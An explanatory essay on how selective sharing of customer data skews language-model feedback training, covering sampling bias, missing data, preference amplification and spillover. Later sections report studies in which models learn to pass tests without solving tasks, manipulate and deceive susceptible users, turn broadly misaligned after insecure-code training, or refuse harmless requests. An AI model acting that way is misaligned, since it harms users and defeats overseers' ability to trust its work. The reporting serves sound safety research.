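A provider that doesn't trust its sharers' data could pay people to judge its model's answers, but these raters may resemble its customers even less than the sharers do. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, about 22% identified as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American. Two contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons.

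Those 40 people mostly judged answers to other people's questions, and as Cai and Li point out, customers know their own questions better. Customers who share also cover far more languages, jobs and tastes than 40 people can. Sharers are therefore probably a better guide than a group like this one to what customers want from everyday tasks.

Having many sharers doesn't make up for their being the wrong people, though. Suppose that 60% of all customers prefer long answers, but only 45% of sharers do. With millions of ratings, the provider would get an answer very close to 45%, which is 15 points off. With 40 customers picked at random, the typical sampling error would be

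$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{40}} \approx 0.077,$$

or about 8 points, so the tiny sample would usually come closer. OpenAI's contractors weren't a random sample of its customers, and could have been off by more than 15 points themselves. The calculation only shows that counting heads can't settle which group is more representative.

The provider has more control over raters. It can't make law firms share their conversations, but it can hire lawyers to judge its legal answers. Those lawyers still need realistic questions, and selective sharing affected the prompts used for InstructGPT too. Many came from customers trying out the model in OpenAI's web-based Playground, where a notice told them that OpenAI might train on their data. Ouyang and colleagues did not use data from customers who had built the model into finished products. The contractors could therefore judge answers to the prompts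 people type when experimenting, but not to the prompts those products sent every day.

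## What the model optimises when only some customers share

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, which is high when the model's answers differ from those the training data favours. A provider that wants to serve all its customers should reduce the average loss across all of them. If it trains only on shared data, it reduces an average that leaves out customers who don't share and counts some sharers much more than others.

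### The intended average and the actual one

Suppose a provider has *N* customers who all send the same amount of traffic. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the average loss on customer *i*'s interactions when the model has weights θ. The intended objective is

$$F(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta).$$

If the provider can train on a fraction $s_i$ of customer *i*'s interactions and treats every example alike, it minimises this instead:

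$$F_{\text{shared}}(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i s_i\,\ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

A customer who shares half its interactions counts 25 times as much as one who shares 2%. If the model failed completely for a customer who shares nothing, the average over shared interactions would not change.

To find the gap between the two, divide the top and bottom of the second fraction by *N*. The bottom becomes the mean sharing rate, $\bar{s}$, and the top becomes the average of $s_i\ell_i$. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. So

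$$F_{\text{shared}}(\theta) - F(\theta) = \frac{\text{Cov}(s, \ell(\theta))}{\bar{s}}.$$

If sharing is unrelated to loss, the covariance between them is zero and the provider can train on whatever data it gets. But training itself tends to make the covariance negative, because it gives the most weight to the loss of customers who share the most. The model then performs better on the provider's own data than it does for customers as a whole.

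Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives the same identity for surveys. It is plain algebra and holds however the data came in. When each customer shares either everything or nothing, it reduces to the earlier formula, in which the gap was (1 − *r*) times the difference between sharers and non-sharers. Meng also splits the gap into three factors:

$$\text{gap} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma,$$

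where ρ is the correlation between being in the data and the quantity of interest, *f* is the fraction of the population in the data, and σ is how much the quantity varies. From a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump. That looks negligible. At that correlation, though, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

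Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, defend a large COVID-19 survey against criticism based on this framework. They object that the framework covers only one goal, estimating a population average, and leaves out measurement error. Deployment feedback has a lot of measurement error, since people click thumbs up out of politeness or accept a line of code and delete it a minute later. A skewed pool can also be good enough for other goals. If the same kinds of people keep sharing, a jump in their complaints after an update is still a useful warning.

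### Consent and participation

The sharing rate covers only the first of the two filters that an interaction has to pass. Morishita (2026), in *Who Trains Matters*, separates them for federated learning, in which many phones or other devices train one shared model and send back weight updates instead of raw data. A device has to enrol, which can depend on the user's consent, and then has to take part in a given round of training, which can depend on its battery or connection. For a chatbot, the equivalent is

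$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{consent}) \times P(\text{usable signal} \mid \text{consent}).$$

The two filters can compound. In the earlier invented example, the provider could train on 80% of personal interactions and 5% of business ones. Suppose that 10% of the personal interactions also produce a usable signal, but only 2% of the business ones do, because much business use is automated and nobody writes back. The inclusion rates are then 8% and 0.1%. With traffic split evenly, personal accounts supply almost 99% of the usable examples, compared with 94% when only consent matters. The second filter could instead favour business data. A coding agent can record in every session whether its edits survive, so the few companies that share their coding sessions could supply more signals per interaction than people who chat.

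A provider has more control over participation than over consent. It can prompt quiet users for ratings or take equal numbers of examples from quiet and talkative ones. But Morishita points out that even if the provider corrects perfectly for participation, the model still optimises for those who enrolled, and further training does not remove the resulting error.

### Three kinds of missing data

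What a provider can learn from incomplete data depends on why the data is missing. If a fault in the logging software deletes every thousandth conversation, the data is missing completely at random, and the remaining conversations are still representative.

Data is "missing at random" when its absence depends only on things that the provider can observe. Suppose businesses share less than private individuals, but the businesses that share want the same things as those that don't. The pooled data then contains too few businesses and gives the wrong average, but the provider knows which accounts are businesses and could give their examples more weight.

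Data is missing not at random when its absence depends on the missing values themselves, even after accounting for everything observed. A law firm may withhold a conversation because of what is in it. Two firms with the same size, plan and location may also differ in how cautious they are, and the provider may see only the less cautious one's data. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) expresses the distinction in one formula. Let *R* be 1 if the provider has a piece of data and 0 if not. The data is missing at random if

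$$P(R = 1 \mid Y_{\text{observed}}, Y_{\text{missing}}) = P(R = 1 \mid Y_{\text{observed}}),$$

so that knowing the missing values would not help anyone predict which ones are missing.

In *FLOSS*, Goetze, Felten and colleagues (2025) argue that data from users who opt out is probably missing not at random. Some users opt out because their data is sensitive. Others may opt out because they are unhappy with the model's answers, in which case the provider loses data from some of its harshest critics.

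Ratings have the same problem even among customers who have agreed to share their data. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) treats thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as missing not at random, because whether users rate an answer can depend on whether they liked it. Suppose 10,000 answers receive 100 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. Half the users could have been satisfied, with everyone clicking 2% of the time, or 80% could have been satisfied, with satisfied users clicking 1.25% of the time and dissatisfied users 5%. Implicit signals, such as whether a user copies an answer, are no easier to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a user who is happy with an answer but doesn't copy it, and notes that some responses draw more reactions than others.

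More data from the customers who already share doesn't solve this. Goetze and colleagues prove that as the number of participating devices grows, training on their data alone converges on the best model for those devices, which is generally not the best model for all devices. In their simulations, adding devices did not improve accuracy unless the training also corrected for the missing ones. Yet the provider becomes more confident as the data grows. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), about the 2024 US presidential election, shows that if the sampled fraction and the correlation stay fixed, the error relative to the poll's stated margin grows with the square root of the sample size. A provider that quadruples both its customers and its sharers therefore has the same error but half the margin of error.

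Recruiting a larger fraction of customers can narrow the gap. In Meng's formula, raising *f* from 1% to 10% cuts the gap by about 70% if the correlation stays the same. But a campaign that recruits more hobbyists could raise the correlation by strengthening the link between sharing and being a hobbyist.

### Different questions with the same good answers

The two averages can differ and still be minimised by the same weights. If one set of weights gives every customer the lowest loss that customer could have, it minimises both averages whatever the sharing rates are. Selective sharing changes the best weights only when customers' needs conflict.

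Suppose sharers mostly write Python and non-sharers mostly maintain old COBOL systems, but both agree on what working code looks like. Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the mix of questions differs between training and use but the right answer to each question doesn't. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that a model flexible enough to represent the right answers will find them from the skewed mix, given enough data. The provider then doesn't need to reweight the data. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that under these conditions ordinary maximum-likelihood training, which makes the observed answers as probable as possible, is optimal among all methods.

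However, rare uses may have too little data. Suppose COBOL programming makes up 1% of traffic and its users share at a tenth of everyone else's rate. A million shared examples will include about 1,000 COBOL examples, compared with 10,000 in a representative million. Statistical error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the error on COBOL would be about three times as large. More data does help here, even from the same sharers, because each additional example teaches the model something true about COBOL. If nobody who uses COBOL shares, the model has to rely on its earlier training and whatever carries over from other programming languages.

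A model that can't represent the right answer to every question has to compromise, and training favours the questions that appear most often in the data. Giving more weight to examples that resemble real use then improves the result. This can matter even for a model with a trillion parameters. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) warns that even very flexible models can have this limitation in practice, and a short round of fine-tuning may not use all of a model's flexibility. For example, it is easier for a model to learn to answer briefly than to learn to answer briefly except on legal questions.

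### Different answers to the same question

Flexibility doesn't help when customers want different answers to the same question. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of 21 language models from about 1,500 people. They found that preferences differed even among people who asked the same thing, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists.

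Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when some people choose for everyone. They let 100 people from one group pick a model by their average ratings, then measured how well other people liked it. People outside the group tended to end up worse off. For instance, a random sample of US men chose models that suited Americans as a whole less well than those chosen by a representative sample of the same size. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when shown alongside others. The study steered many of the conversations toward values and controversial subjects, so it probably overstates how much customers disagree about everyday work such as spreadsheet formulas, where people mostly want one that works.

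Even in practical work, customers can disagree about how much a model should do without permission. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy up a project. The agent could delete the files that look unused, or it could list them and ask first. The numbers below are invented.

| Customers | Share of traffic | Sharing rate | Want the agent to act without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
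| Ordinary companies | 60% | 2% | 30% |
| Regulated firms, such as banks | 20% | 0% | 10% |

Across all traffic, the proportion of requests in which the customer wants the agent to go ahead is

$$0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 36\%.$$

In the shared data it is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.02 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.0836}{0.112} \approx 74.6\%.$$

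Small developers send a fifth of the traffic but supply 89% of the shared data. Most requests come from people who want the agent to ask before acting, but in the shared data a large majority want it to act without asking. The proportion who want it to act is 38.6 points higher in the shared data than across all requests. The covariance formula gives the same gap when the covariance between sharing and wanting the agent to act (0.0433) is divided by the mean sharing rate (0.112). The correlation in Meng's formula is 0.29, so millions of shared interactions would estimate the true proportion about as well as one or two interactions picked at random.

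This calculation assumes that within each group, sharers and non-sharers want the same thing. If the more cautious small developers are the ones who opt out, the true figure is below 36% and the gap is larger.

If a flexible model could distinguish banks from hobbyists, it could learn to be careful with banks and bold with hobbyists, without favouring either group. A bank's written instructions might mention that it is a bank. But the model would need training data from banks to learn this behaviour, and in the example banks share nothing. A bank can still instruct the agent to ask first, provided the bank knows that the default has changed.

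Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a model fitted to everyone's pooled choices, with no record of who made them, has the same average effect on people's welfare as a procedure that picks a random contributor for each question and answers as that person would. When someone at a bank asks the agent to tidy a project, that procedure would pick a small developer about nine times out of ten. The result assumes that the training questions match those in use, and that people's preferences depend in a simple linear way on features of the answers.

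### How preference tuning enlarges a majority

Supervised fine-tuning on the shared data would lead the agent to act without asking roughly 74.6% of the time, because it predicts the examples best by matching their frequencies. Preference tuning can push this rate much higher.

If a fraction *p* of people prefer acting to asking, the standard reward model gives acting a reward that is higher by ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Tuning then maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty has strength β, and π₀ gives the starting model's probabilities, the best solution is

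$$\frac{\pi(\text{act})}{\pi(\text{ask})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{act})}{\pi_0(\text{ask})} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves an equivalent result and shows that it also applies to direct preference optimisation. The exponent magnifies the effect of selective sharing. Suppose the starting model acts half the time and β is 0.25, which makes the exponent 4. In the shared data, the odds in favour of acting are 0.746 to 0.254, or 2.94 to 1. Raised to the fourth power, they become about 75 to 1, so the tuned agent acts without asking 98.7% of the time. With data from all traffic, the odds would be 0.5625 to 1, which become 0.1 to 1 when raised to the fourth power, and the tuned agent would act without asking 9.1% of the time.

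| Penalty strength β | Acts without asking, trained on all traffic | Acts without asking, trained on shared data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 74.6% |
| 0.25 | 9.1% | 98.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 99.998% |

Slocum and colleagues report that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so 0.25 is a fairly mild choice. A cautious starting model wouldn't help much. One that acted without asking only 10% of the time would do so 89% of the time after tuning on the shared data with β at 0.25. The top row, where the model's behaviour matches the proportions in its data, corresponds to the case of random contributors described by Wojtowicz and colleagues.

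When opinion in the data is almost evenly split, small changes in who shares can have large effects. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that, if training does not constrain the model, a tiny shift in the sizes of two opposed groups flips it from always giving one answer to always giving the other. In the example above, the shared data would be evenly split if ordinary companies shared 25% of their interactions. With β at 0.1, if they shared 30% instead of 20%, the agent would act without asking 30% of the time instead of 75%, even if no customer changed their mind.

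The formula describes the best possible solution to the training problem, and a real training run can stop well short of it. Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, tested this on answers from a question-and-answer site for academics. Answers posted on Mondays received higher scores, probably because more people visited the site early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of those answers, about a seventh of the total, and trained models on the data. The word "Happy" appeared in 1.1% of answers before this training, 13.7% after supervised fine-tuning (close to its frequency in the data) and 21.2% after direct preference optimisation. Preference tuning amplified the pattern, though far less than in the table, perhaps partly because the preference for Monday's answers was weak.

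Exaggerating the majority's preferences can be useful when the minority is careless, because everyone then gets better answers. Slocum and colleagues mention a widely used preference dataset in which raters disagree 37% of the time, much of it probably because of random error. Selective sharing makes exaggerating the majority riskier, since the majority in the data may be a minority of the customers.

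Some researchers propose training methods that keep the model's answers in proportion to people's preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this preference matching and recommends it for questions with no single correct answer. Slocum and colleagues achieve something similar by rewarding variety separately from closeness to the starting model. In the example, either method would bring the agent down from 98.7% to about 74.6%, which is still twice the true figure. Customers also may not want proportionality here, because an agent that asked before deleting files a random quarter of the time would annoy small developers and alarm banks.

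### Representative of whom?

All these calculations treat traffic as the thing the model should represent. Suppose the provider counts accounts instead, and that 95% of them belong to small developers, 4% to ordinary companies and 1% to regulated firms. The true proportion is then

$$0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.04 \times 0.3 + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 77.3\%.$$

The shared data, at 74.6%, is now within three percentage points of the target. A provider that counts accounts could call it representative, while one that counts traffic would call the same data badly skewed. The revenue row below uses another set of invented shares.

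| What the provider counts | Small developers | Ordinary companies | Regulated firms | Want the agent to act without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 20% | 60% | 20% | 36% |
| Accounts | 95% | 4% | 1% | 77.3% |
| Revenue | 10% | 60% | 30% | 29% |
| Shared data | 89% | 11% | 0% | 74.6% |

Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace how people have used "representative" to mean typical, proportionate, accurate or inclusive, among other things. No sample can match a population in every respect. The shared data is close to the average across accounts, but it isn't inclusive, because it contains no regulated firms. If the provider tuned its agent on this data, these firms would get an agent that nearly always acts without asking, although only a tenth of them want that. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that models chosen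 by 100 white Americans seemed to suit the US population slightly better on average than those chosen by a representative sample of 100, but left non-white Americans worse off.

Traffic is a natural target for a provider that wants each answer to be as good as possible, because each behaviour counts as often as it occurs. But this gives automated systems a lot of weight, since one company's script that sends a million requests overnight counts as much as a million people who ask one question each. Counting accounts instead avoids this problem, but it gives a hobbyist who logs in twice a year the same weight as a bank with 50,000 employees.

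A provider needs revenue to stay in business, and a few customers can supply much of it. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that more than 500 customers were each spending over a million dollars a year. Less than two months later, Outlook Business' *Anthropic has signed a massive deal with Google and Broadcom* (2026) put the number above 1,000. According to Sacra, a research firm, the five largest customers brought in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A model tuned to represent revenue would give those five companies about a quarter of the total weight, but a model tuned on shared data gives them no weight if they keep their data private.

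The people affected by a model are the hardest group to represent. They include a deployer's end users and people who never use the model, such as a patient whose records an agent edits or someone who receives its sales emails. Reweighting customers' data can't reveal these people's views, because a hospital may want an agent that works quickly while the patient would rather it took the time to check. The provider would have to ask the affected people separately.

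An average can also hide serious harm to a few customers. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested several ways of combining the preferences of 2,387 people about language models' answers. Under ordinary pooled training, some people did worse than they would have with a model that chose between answers at random. Even a model that maximised average welfare left some people in this position. The researchers could prevent this by setting a minimum level of welfare for each person, though this lowered average welfare. A provider could set such a minimum for regulated firms, but because those firms share no data, it would first have to find out what they want.

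The right target also depends on why the provider is using the feedback. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for people who judge a model's answers: extending the designers' judgment to new cases, providing evidence, and exercising authority over how the model behaves. The paper is mainly about hired annotators, but the distinction is useful for customers too. If a provider wants to know whether code runs, small developers can supply good evidence for everyone, even though they are unusual. If it wants to know how often customers prefer to be asked before an agent deletes something, it needs a sample that matches the population it has chosen.

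Coyne argues that annotators can have authority over a model's behaviour only if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the designers agree to be bound by their judgements. Customers who left a data setting on meet neither condition, so the agreement of a majority of them gives the provider no special right to impose a behaviour on a bank that disagrees. Coyne recommends choosing the annotators' role separately for each aspect of a model's behaviour. A provider could then use sharers' feedback freely to fix broken code, but consult a wider group before changing when its agent asks for permission.

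## How one group's feedback changes the model for everyone

In the example of the file-deleting agent, small developers supplied most of the feedback and banks supplied none. The trained agent's behaviour toward banks therefore depends on spillover, meaning changes learned from one group's data that also affect how the model behaves toward others. Spillover can help, as when small developers teach the agent to handle dates correctly and banks benefit too. It does harm when the groups want different things, or when training also strengthens a habit that nobody asked for.

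### Why lessons travel

A training step changes weights that help to produce answers to all sorts of prompts. Suppose the step rewards answer *a* to a sharer's prompt *x*. If the step is small, the log-probability of answer *b* to a non-sharer's prompt *y* changes by roughly

$$\Delta \log \pi(b \mid y) \approx \eta\, A\; \nabla \log \pi(a \mid x) \cdot \nabla \log \pi(b \mid y),$$

where η is the size of the step and *A* is how far the reward was above average. Each ∇ term lists how strongly an answer's log-probability responds to each weight, and the dot multiplies matching entries and adds them up. If the same adjustments make both answers more likely, rewarding *a* also promotes *b*. If the two answers depend on different weights, the non-sharer notices nothing. A bank's request to tidy a project probably has much in common with a hobbyist's, and little in common with a request to translate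 a poem.

A habit can also spread without anyone rewarding it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a habit that is visible in the text of an answer,

$$\text{change in the habit's average level} = \text{Cov}(\omega, s),$$

where *s* measures how much of the habit an answer shows, and ω is the answer's probability after the training step divided by its probability before. Suppose an agent skips the confirmation question in 20% of sessions. Those sessions finish sooner, so users like them more, and an update multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of all other sessions by 0.95. The covariance is 0.04, so skipping rises from 20% to 24%, although the reward had nothing to do with confirmation questions.

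Soubki and colleagues first checked this in a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's quality, but a habit still became more common when it tended to accompany good answers and rarer when it tended to accompany bad ones. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint, and rewarded only correct answers. The formula closely tracked how much wrong hints swayed the model.

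The formula works for any set of prompts, including the kinds that non-sharers send. But a provider can calculate ω only after the update, so it can't use the formula to predict which habits will spread.

### The goblins

The best-documented spillover in a commercial chatbot is ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces over several versions. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began investigating its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the investigation. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

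The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and this time OpenAI found that the creatures were especially common among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its instructions asked for a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

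The instructions explain part of that gap. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used Codex to compare outputs with and without creature words on the same tasks. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet as goblin mentions rose during training with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The habit could spread and still appear confined to Nerdy responses because the starting rates were so different. If Nerdy responses had 780 goblin mentions per 100,000 and all other responses had 10, doubling both rates would give 1,560 and 20. Anyone comparing the absolute increases might conclude that the habit had not spread.

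Mentions of goblins then got into the training data for later models. Developers often fine-tune a model on answers that an earlier model wrote, and OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, and it still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy personality.

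OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it had to rely on an instruction. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which tells the model never to "talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the creature references.

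The reward in this case came from OpenAI, not from customers' clicks, and nobody's decision to withhold data affected it. The goblins are therefore evidence that a habit can spread from a small part of a product to the rest, but not that selective sharing has caused this. The evidence is also observational, since OpenAI doesn't report training a second model without the Nerdy reward to see whether the goblins disappeared.

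### What makes a habit spread further

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled version in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* by teaching models to mention goblins on purpose. They also taught three other habits: flattering the user, reasoning briefly, and passing the visible tests on a coding task without solving it. They trained two small open models on each of the four habits under each of 15 system prompts, the kind of written instructions deployers use, which produced 120 trained models. They then tested each one under the prompts it hadn't been trained with.

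Habits spread most when the training prompt was close to the model's default. Before training, the researchers measured each prompt's distance from the default by comparing the model's internal activity under that prompt with its activity when it had no special instructions. Greater distance correlated with the habit staying confined to its training prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. They propose that the model's other personas are built on a default one, so changing the default changes them too.

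The table gives results for models that learned a habit under the ordinary prompt "You are a helpful assistant". For the last column, training also penalised the model for changing its answers when it had no special instructions.

| Habit | Model | Rate under the training prompt | Rate under other prompts | Rate under other prompts, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | Qwen3-4B | 56.0% | 39.4% | 4.5% |
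| Mentioning goblins | Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 50.5% | 6.1% |
| Passing tests without solving the task | Qwen3-4B | 69.0% | 69.5% | 10.7% |
| Passing tests without solving the task | Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9% | 87.1% | 24.5% |

With the penalty, the habits became much rarer outside the training prompt. Under that prompt, they were about as common as before, and in some cases more common. So spillover can happen when weights are shared, but it isn't inevitable.

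Earlier training also affects how widely a habit spreads. When Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under a specialised prompt, its rate of goblin mentions was 63.5 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others. If the model had already learned the habit under its default prompt, the gap was only 4.8 points. A first round of goblin training also made a different habit, flattery, spread more widely when the model learned it later.

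These findings suggest that lessons from personal accounts should reach deployers' products more easily than the reverse. People with personal accounts share data by default, and most of them probably talk to something close to the provider's standard assistant. Deployers write their own instructions, which may be far from the standard ones. This extrapolates from small models and fixed system prompts, though, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds when the context comes from the conversation itself.

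A model can learn to limit a habit to prompts that contain a recognisable cue, but it may pick the wrong cue. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out that developers assemble training data from separate collections, each with its own purpose and accidental style. Models can learn to treat the style as a signal. When the researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request, apparently because it contained words like "invoice" and "voucher". The researchers traced similar failures in Tülu 3, whose training data is public, to specific patterns in that data.

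Shared customer data also has its own style. If most of it is casual requests about Python, an agent might learn to act boldly on such requests and cautiously on others. That would protect a bank whose staff write formal requests about COBOL, but not a bank engineer who writes casual ones about Python.

### A model that singles out a few users

In the goblin case, a habit from 2.5% of responses spread to the rest. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, where models learned to behave badly toward 2% of users and normally toward everyone else.

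Researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on feedback from simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. They treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model on both sets with a method that doesn't need pairs of answers. They repeated this for several rounds, collecting new feedback on the latest version each time.

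In one of the four settings, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as gambling, drinking or theft. Most users gave higher ratings to sensible advice, but a susceptible minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful plans. Each conversation began with a short description of the user, and the descriptions of susceptible users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving the other users appropriate advice.

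The chatbot could identify susceptible users even when their descriptions didn't mention gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the descriptions differed only in saying that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. In another version, the openings were identical, so the chatbot could tell users apart only by what they said next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others, so with this weaker cue, harm spilled over to people whose feedback had discouraged it.

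This targeting is hard to notice. When 2% of its training users were susceptible, the therapy model scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Some harmful behavior also carried over to other settings. A model that had learned to nudge users toward risky choices also lied about bookings, although it had never trained on bookings.

The simulated users may have been easier to exploit than real ones, and the main model is small and old, although Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights also learned harmful behaviour. For selective sharing, a more important difference is that the other 98% of users took part in the training. Their ratings penalised bad advice, so the model earned the highest reward by telling the two groups apart. Non-sharers provide no ratings, so they can't penalise behaviour that sharers reward. In this respect they are more like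 the ChatGPT users who hadn't chosen Nerdy, whose conversations the Nerdy reward never covered. Unless other training data counteracts the effect, a provider should expect behaviour learned from sharers to spread to non-sharers wherever their requests are similar.

### Narrow data and broad traits

The effects of training can reach well beyond the subject of the training data. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original discovery, in which researchers trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

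Narrow training doesn't always cause broader misbehavior. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models and found the effect consistently in only two, which had 235 billion and 671 billion weights. It usually appeared late, after the model had mostly learned the task. In five of the seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of the new skill. These results are reassuring about careful training, but less so about commercial models, which can be larger than any of those tested.

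In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the original model's internal activity on 822 test prompts with its activity on the harmful training data. The closer the two were, the more malicious the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. Presenting the same content in a different format, such as medical advice rewritten as code, roughly halved the effect. Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model adopts an evil persona, while Zhao and colleagues explain their own results through personas. As of November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause of such broad effects as contested.

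Bad examples in a feedback pool will usually be mixed with a much larger number of good ones. Dubiński and colleagues tested this kind of dilution by training GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions when they came with instructions to fill in a code template. The good examples had mostly hidden the problem, which reappeared when the prompt resembled the bad examples.

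Something similar could happen if hobbyists accepted insecure code because they didn't know how to check it. An attacker could also cause it deliberately. A provider that tested the updated model on general questions might miss the problem, while a company that used the model for coding was affected most. However, real feedback is likely to be far milder than these datasets, and the experiments don't establish how much bad feedback it would take to harm a commercial model.

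*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment in subliminal learning. A model instructed to love cats writes lists of numbers, and another model trained on those lists sometimes comes to prefer cats, although the lists never mention them. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) finds that preferences can also pass through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text despite heavy filtering, with a strong effect for two of five traits.

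The effect seems fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained only a small set of added weights, a common shortcut called LoRA, but not when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one case, 50% of a model's answers named wolves under the system prompt used in training, but only 13% did with no system prompt. Repeated training doesn't usually strengthen the effect. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), most of the seven traits faded or held steady when models trained on each other's outputs over several rounds.

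A preference can pass from one model to another through scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a small model wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored them. The small model never saw anything the judge wrote, but its preferences still shifted toward the judge's animal in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment. The shifts were small, on the order of a 7% change in the relative probability of two animals' names. When the judge came from a different model family, the researchers detected no transfer.

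None of these experiments tests whether ratings from human customers can carry hidden preferences in this way. The results are more relevant to how a provider uses the feedback. A provider that scores conversations with a related model, or trains on answers that an earlier version wrote, could pass on traits that neither it nor its customers intended, as happened more visibly with the goblins.

### Influence and leakage

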